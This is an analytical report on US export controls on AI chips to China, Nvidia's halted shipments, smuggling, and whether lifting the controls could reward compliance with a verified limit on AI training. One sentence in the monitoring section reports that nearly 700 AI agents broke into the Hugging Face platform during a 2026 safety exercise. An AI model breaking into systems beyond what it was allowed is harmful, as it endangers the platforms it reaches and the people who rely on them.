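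Fear of withdrawal only partly explains Beijing's policy. A chip keeps working after the seller loses its licence, so a country that expects to lose access has a reason to stockpile. China also seems to have wanted to keep part of the market for its own chipmakers. According to the report in The Information, officials would allow limited purchases of H200s for training AI models but wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference, which means running trained models. Beijing may also have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the Trump administration refused to approve for China.

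CNA says Chinese chips have yet to match some of the H200's capabilities, especially for training and in combination with Nvidia's software. *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a CNA story first published in the Financial Times, reports that in late November 2026 China's leading AI companies still relied heavily on Nvidia processors for their most important models. Renewed access to Nvidia chips would therefore be worth more for training than for inference. Sales of Chinese chips are a poor guide to how fast they are catching up, because companies may be buying them on official instructions.

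### Suppliers, lenders and the risk of smuggling

Many companies besides Nvidia take part in a chip sale. TSMC manufactures the chip, other firms supply the memory and build the server, and a distributor or cloud company may stand between Nvidia and the final user. Most of them earn less from a Chinese order than Nvidia does but could lose access to American technology or customers if it goes wrong, so they will probably be more cautious.

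There is little public evidence that the companies needed to make, test, ship, insure and finance H200 chips have refused licensed business. If hundreds of thousands of the chips did reach Hong Kong, TSMC, the memory makers, the testing laboratories and the shippers all did their work. No insurer or lender seems to have publicly refused to cover or finance a licensed sale, though companies rarely announce such decisions.

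Nvidia's halt is the most likely case of overcompliance. The shipments were legal, and the company had fought for the right to make them. But it stopped during a political scandal, after Huang resigned on 12 November following reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. On 17 November Nvidia also created a board committee to oversee national security policy and export compliance. Dilin Wu, a market strategist quoted by CBS News, thought the company was trying to reassure regulators. But China was accepting few deliveries anyway, so Nvidia may have stopped a trade it no longer expected to grow. If Beijing approves large imports and Nvidia still declines to ship, fear of the US authorities would be the more convincing explanation.

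Some refusals that look like overcompliance are responses to new rules. On 16 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also began requiring them for any data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H200s provide. According to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026), operators already serving such customers had 90 days to apply.

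Nvidia then told the manufacturers that build its chips into servers to stop shipping to the four Asian countries. Since those shipments now needed licences, stopping them was mostly ordinary compliance. The disruption was worse because the department had given "no guidance on execution", as an executive at a cloud company put it, and nobody knew how to apply.

The new rules also affected banks. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. After the rules appeared, some bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, according to the Financial Times story. The project might never get the licence it needed, so they had a sound commercial reason to wait. A better test of overcompliance would be whether they still refused to lend after Aolani had obtained the licence.

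When chip suppliers earlier refused business that needed no licence, they did so because they suspected particular customers. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, when companies in Singapore could still buy its chips without a licence. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei processor, though Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. US export rules forbid a sale if the seller knows the buyer will break them, so a supplier that ignores signs of smuggling risks breaking the rules itself.

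Diversion is a real problem. *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială* reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with allegedly diverting about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Huang acknowledged to congressional investigators in early December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. A chip can change hands several times after delivery, which makes it harder to trace than a payment between two banks. A distributor that turns away an unfamiliar buyer may be protecting itself from involvement in a crime, even if that buyer is honest.

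Even a company with a valid licence faces political risk. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) criticised approvals that the Commerce Department had lawfully granted. It also accused Nvidia of asking to use possible smuggling fronts in its sales to China. Nvidia replied that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

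On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", and told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A licence would have protected Nvidia from being charged with exporting without permission, but not from that hearing or a new law against future sales.

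## Could lifting chip restrictions be a credible reward for keeping an AI agreement?

When the United States let China buy the H20 and the H200, it asked for no limits on Chinese AI development in return. No government seems to have offered to end chip controls in exchange for such limits, so there is no past case to study. A state could count on such an offer only if five things were true:

1. Inspectors can verify the target's compliance well enough for the sender to act on their findings.
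2. The sender still wants to lift the restrictions once the target has complied.
3. The sender has the legal power to lift them.
4. Chip sales resume once the law allows them.
5. The relief lasts long enough to repay the target for what it gave up.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of these five were 90 percent likely and independent of the others. The chance of all five would be only 59 percent. If the sender's willingness were only 40 percent likely, the chance would fall to 26 percent, and it could not exceed 40 percent even if the other four were certain. Willingness is probably the least likely of the five, because US officials defend chip controls largely as a way to deny computing power to a rival.

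### What published proposals offer

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies commit to regulating their most advanced AI, sharing its benefits with states that would otherwise gain little, and using export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, but he thinks China would seriously weaken the scheme if it built its own chip industry outside it. He does not explain how the United States would end its existing controls on a state that joined.

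*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty. The United States and China would lead a halt to work on AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than developers used for models near the state of the art in 2025. Chip sales between members would have "a presumption of approval", and sales to non-members a presumption of denial.

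That presumption would protect China less than it seems to. A technical body would have to approve every chip transfer, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. A US president could therefore block a shipment to China without leaving the treaty.

Other proposals make access to chips depend on a state's conduct. The "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would restrict large exports of advanced chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that members receive technical support and use export controls to keep high-end hardware from non-members. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers and using chips as leverage in deals with geopolitical swing states.

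### Whether inspectors could verify compliance

A limit on large training runs is easier to check than most promises about AI, because they need thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues propose giving members 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, into declared facilities. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check what the chips were doing.

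Hidden chips are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. They estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level of training. At the same efficiency, 1,000 would take about 12 days. A state could therefore break the limit at a site inspectors might well miss, though one run just over the limit would matter less than a sustained secret programme.

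The sender must decide how much doubt to accept. Suppose it thinks the target is as likely to cheat as to comply, and that inspectors clear 95 percent of compliant states but also 30 percent of cheats. A clean report would raise the chance that the target is complying from 50 to 76 percent, and a second, independent one would raise it to 91 percent. This supports granting relief in stages, though two inspections could miss the same hidden site for the same reason.

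Inspectors would also have to work on site for some years, because developing chips that outsiders could reliably monitor remotely would take two to five years, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. O'Keefe says nobody yet knows whether monitoring is possible at a cost that states would accept.

The agreement must also specify who decides whether a country has complied. Under MIRI's draft, a council initially made up of the United States and China could rule on violations only by consensus. Read literally, this means each country would have to agree to a finding against itself. The Iran deal had a better trigger, since US relief began as soon as the Secretary of State confirmed that international inspectors had verified Iran's work.

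### Whether the sender would still want to lift the controls

A state that keeps a safety agreement may still be a military and commercial rival. If the sender restricted chips to hold back that rival, it will still have much of its reason to restrict them after the rival complies.

US officials from two administrations have described the controls in those terms. In November 2023 President Biden told Xi Jinping that the United States would not supply technology that China could use against American forces, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Limite à inteligência artificial na guerra é raro consenso* (2023). The newspaper also reported a perception in China that joining an initiative on AI and nuclear weapons might temporarily hold off new chip curbs. Washington had announced a round of curbs less than a month earlier.

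On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American AI companies to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same week, President Trump suggested to Fox News that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, after newer chips had overtaken them (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). That condition depends on how fast Nvidia improves its chips, so China could not meet it sooner by accepting limits on its AI.

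Even friendly states face a similar condition. CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States work with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook the United States in computing power.

The best reply is that chip controls serve several purposes, and a verified limit on dangerous development would meet one of them. Suppose that selling China unlimited chips would reduce US security by 10 units, of which 5 come from the risk that China builds dangerously capable systems, 3 from military use of ordinary ones, and 2 from lost commercial advantage. A training limit that removed 4 of the first 5 would reduce the loss to 6.

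The limit would also be valuable in itself, because it would cover systems that China could otherwise train on the chips it already has. If the United States valued the limit at 7 and lost 6 by selling chips, it would gain 1 by lifting the controls to keep the agreement alive. If its loss from military use were 5 instead of 3, its total loss from selling chips would be 8, and it would do better to let the agreement fail. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much the sender fears uses of AI that the agreement does not cover.

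The credibility of the reward also depends on whether the target can take back its concession. If China could resume large training runs the next day, the United States would lose the whole benefit of 7 by withholding chips. If China had instead dismantled its biggest data centres, the United States could keep both the controls and most of the benefit, so it would have little reason to lift them. Iran had already disabled its Arak reactor when it lost its sanctions relief in 2018. A limit that the target can reverse gives the sender less security but makes the promised reward more believable.

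Monitoring could reduce the remaining fears. Scher and colleagues note that, with the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cabling that lets a data centre run existing models but makes large training runs impractical. The United States could then supply computing power for hospitals and offices with some assurance that nobody was using it to build a more dangerous system.

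But existing models can do harm too. Nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A limit on training new models would not stop a government from using existing ones to attack hospitals or power grids.

Military use would be especially hard to rule out. Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, because armies and intelligence agencies would otherwise refuse to take part. The United States would then have to rely more on automated checks at the data centres it worried about most.

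The United States might worry less about its lead if it accepted the same limit as China, since neither country would be racing to build the next system. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American technological lead, but argue that continuing the race would be worse. Trump administration officials did not share that view in November 2026.

A promise to lift chip restrictions is easier to believe when the target is not a rival. The United States restricts chip exports to Malaysia mainly to stop Chinese companies from using the chips there. If Malaysia could show who was using its data centres, it would remove most of the reason for the restrictions. China has no similar way to remove the reason for its restrictions, which is that it competes with the United States. An American promise to lift every chip restriction on China would not be credible at present.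 But a promise to allow older chips for monitored data centres might be, because the United States has already licensed older chips on much weaker conditions.

### Legal power, resumed trade and lasting relief

A president can still end most chip controls without Congress, though the ban in the defence bill would remove his power to decide on Blackwell-class chips. Legislators may try again if that ban fails. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, expected support from both parties for chip legislation in the next Congress. The current president may therefore have more power than his successors to offer chips in return for limits on AI.

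Trade might not resume even if Washington lifted the restrictions, since Beijing held back purchases of the H200 chip after Washington had allowed them. The research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

An agreement could further reduce China's demand for American chips, which would make lifting the restrictions a weaker reward. If China gave up large training runs, it would need fewer chips for training, where American chips have their clearest advantage. It would mostly want chips to run existing models, and a Chinese analyst told Global Times that processors from Huawei and Cambricon could already handle many of those tasks.

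MIRI's draft would instead support Chinese demand for American chips, because it would also restrict research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them. China could not easily develop chips to match American ones, so American chips would stay attractive for longer. China would also depend more on a supplier that could cut it off.

Relief might not last, because relations between the two governments depend heavily on their leaders. Trump, who had two years left in office, told Xi in November that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). A data centre that takes four years to repay its cost would not break even until after Trump left office.

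### What the sender cannot take back

The United States revoked General License X, which immediately stopped new sales of Iranian oil and kept Iran from spending later payments. Reimposing chip controls would be less effective, because BIS can stop future shipments but cannot retrieve chips already running in a Chinese data centre.

Suppose each year's delivery of chips is worth 10 units to the target, spread evenly over the chips' four-year working life. If the sender stops sales after two years, the target has used 7.5 of the 20 units delivered and will still get the other 12.5 over the next three years. A sender that expects to discover cheating late therefore has good reason to delay the first delivery. O'Keefe warns of the same danger, that a state could leave the agreement and still "walk away with shared assets".

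The target has the opposite worry, because its chips will wear out or become obsolete. If it has let its own chip industry shrink in the meantime, it will need new American chips, which the sender could then refuse to sell.

| Form of access | What the sender can stop | What the target keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already delivered | Repairs and software updates | The chips, for a few years |
| Chips on order | The whole delivery | Nothing, unless the contract provides compensation |
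| Computing power rented abroad | All future use | Models and results it has already produced |
| Chipmaking equipment | Servicing and spare parts | Machines that can make chips for years if it can maintain them |

Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips because they worry that a country could join the agreement, build a chip industry with imported machines and then withdraw. The council would have to approve each sale of equipment between members, based on the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or leave the agreement.

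A remote off switch would make it easier to revoke chips after delivery. MIRI's draft includes switches that would let the council disable chips when it could not verify compliance. This would ease the sender's fear of delivering too early, but it would make the target more dependent. China summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and would be unlikely to welcome a chip that a foreign government could turn off. Because the council would decide by consensus, the United States could not switch off China's chips alone, but China could also block a shutoff after cheating.

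### An invented agreement in four stages

Suppose a rival state with 500,000 advanced AI chips agrees with the United States to limit its largest training runs. Both governments accept an international inspectorate that neither can overrule. US officials sign the first licences in advance, to take effect when the inspectorate reports.

| Stage | What the target does | Who certifies it | What the United States lifts | Legal act |
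|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Months 1 to 6 | Declares its large data centres and lets inspectors count the chips | The inspectorate | Limits on renting computing power abroad | BIS licences for the data-centre operators |
| 2. Months 7 to 18 | Keeps to the training limit under continuous monitoring | The inspectorate, every three months | The bar on 50,000 older chips, in four equal lots | BIS licences, one for each clean report |
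| 3. Months 19 to 36 | Opens undeclared sites to inspection at short notice | The inspectorate, after the United States has had 30 days to present contrary evidence | Licence requirements for chips up to a set performance, and the listing of companies under monitoring | A new BIS rule, and votes of the Entity List committee |
| 4. From year 4 | Keeps the limit and continues to accept inspections | The inspectorate, every year | Any ban in statute, and limits on servicing chipmaking tools | An act that Congress passed at the start, BIS licences, and Dutch and Japanese licences |

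In the first six months, the United States risks very little. If the target hides a data centre, BIS can cancel the rental licences, and the target keeps only the results it has already produced. If the United States breaks its promise, the target loses the rented computing power and cannot make the locations of its data centres secret again. Scher and colleagues point out that consolidated chips are easier to watch and to disable, which would worry a government that feared attack.

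Once deliveries begin, each lot contains 12,500 chips. A target that cheats after the second lot keeps 25,000 American chips, which increase its original stock by 5 percent. Small lots cannot prevent banned training, since 12,500 chips as powerful as H100s could reach MIRI's proposed limit in less than a day. They only limit how much the United States adds to the target's existing capacity. If the United States stops after the second lot, the target loses the other 25,000 chips and about six months of training its best models, but it can start training again.

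Both sides have more to lose once BIS lifts the general licence requirement. Suppose the target's companies buy another 200,000 chips. If the target then cheats, it will have 50% more chips than it started with. If a new US president restores the controls, those companies will have written software for American chips they can no longer replace, and the target's own chip suppliers will have lost several years of orders.

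By the fourth year, cheating by the target would harm the United States most, because a chip factory with well-maintained machines could supply the target for years. A withdrawal would hurt the target most if its factories relied on American, Dutch and Japanese engineers to keep running. The final stage is therefore the least likely to happen, and a target should judge the agreement mainly by what it would receive before then.

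Relief in this order favours the sender at first but exposes it to more risk later. The target could ask for a small delivery of chips in the first six months in return for disclosing locations that it cannot make secret again. A delivery of 5,000 chips would add only 1 percent to the target's stock, so the United States could probably agree to it.

### What different designs would fix

The staged agreement combines several devices, each aimed at a different way in which relief can fail.

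| Design | Failure it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by Congress in advance | A target complies, then waits for a repeal that never comes | It needs 60 votes in the Senate before the target has done anything |
| Multi-year licences | Companies stay away because they expect an early withdrawal | BIS can revoke a licence unless something else stops it |
| Automatic expiry of restrictions | Controls last because nobody acts to end them | A president can issue new ones |
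| Delisting on stated criteria | Officials add new demands, or one department blocks removal | Somebody must still judge whether a company meets the criteria |
| Allied participation | Other governments' controls keep equipment and parts away | One ally can delay relief for everyone |
| Remote computing access | The sender fears handing over chips it cannot recover | The target depends on the sender every day |

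Approving relief in advance would do the most to make it last, but only if Congress wrote the act carefully. An act that ended a chip ban once inspectors certified compliance would remove the need for a second vote. But it would not stop the next president from using the Export Controls Act to reimpose the same restrictions through a BIS rule. To prevent that, Congress would also have to forbid such controls unless inspectors had found a breach. Many legislators would object to giving an international inspectorate that much influence over US security policy.

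Longer licences would help companies that need time to recover their costs. A four-year project on one-year licences needs three renewals. If BIS has a 90 percent chance of granting each one, the project has a 73 percent chance of running its full term. A single four-year licence would remove the need for renewals. But if BIS could cancel it at will, a buyer would still need compensation written into the contract.

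An AI agreement could end each chip restriction on a fixed date unless inspectors reported a breach. Automatic expiry would have helped Moldova, which waited more than fifteen years for release from the Jackson–Vanik amendment, largely because Congress had little reason to act. So far, the United States has instead used automatic dates to restore restrictions. Its rule on affiliates of listed companies, for example, returns on 10 January 2027 if nobody acts.

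Stated criteria would help companies on the Entity List most, because they must now win a unanimous committee vote without knowing exactly what they have to prove. An agreement could require the committee to remove a company after, for example, two years of inspections with no diversion to the military. Members could still disagree about what counts as diversion, so an outside inspector's finding would need to settle the question.

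Allied participation could also make relief harder to withdraw, if the allies had agreed to keep supplying a target that complied. For example, the Netherlands could refuse to stop servicing chipmaking machines in China if the United States left an agreement that China was keeping. The United States could still apply pressure, because its rules apply to many foreign products made with American technology.

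Renting out computing power best addresses the sender's fears. The benefits O'Keefe suggests sharing include dedicated capacity for running AI models, which a supplier could provide without handing over any chips. The supplier could cut off a cheating state within hours and record how much computing power it used. For the same reason, no government would want to run its hospitals or its army on such a service for long. Rental is therefore more useful as a first reward than as the final one. The United States moved the other way in November 2026, when it restricted Chinese companies' access to such rentals.

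These designs would help mostly where the sender was already willing to lift controls but the target doubted that the next official, legislature or president would be. None of them would make a sender want to lift controls it valued for holding back a rival.

### US–China talks since September 2026

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the next exchange by November.

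The two governments kept chip controls out of the announcement. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the American side had taken national-security export controls "off the table" in that week's trade talks. China's foreign ministry listed eight results of the summit, including the AI dialogue, and did not mention export controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found the omission strange, because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. He told The Korea Times that Beijing had become more confident in its own chips.

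The planned dialogue is modest. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a speech in which Bessent said the two countries would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warned the other. Inspectors checking a training limit would also need reliable reports from companies, so the channel could help prepare for verification. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the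 most that was possible given the two countries' relationship.

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. The new US rule on foreign data centres took effect the same day. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, but the official Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls (Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*).

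Bessent said that the two countries' competition for supremacy would not affect their understanding on military AI. Keeping the two issues separate made the understanding easier to reach, since neither leader had to concede anything on chips, but it also means that China gained no claim to chips by accepting it. Neither government has described any inspection that could show whether the other was keeping its word. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before their trade truce was due to end, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
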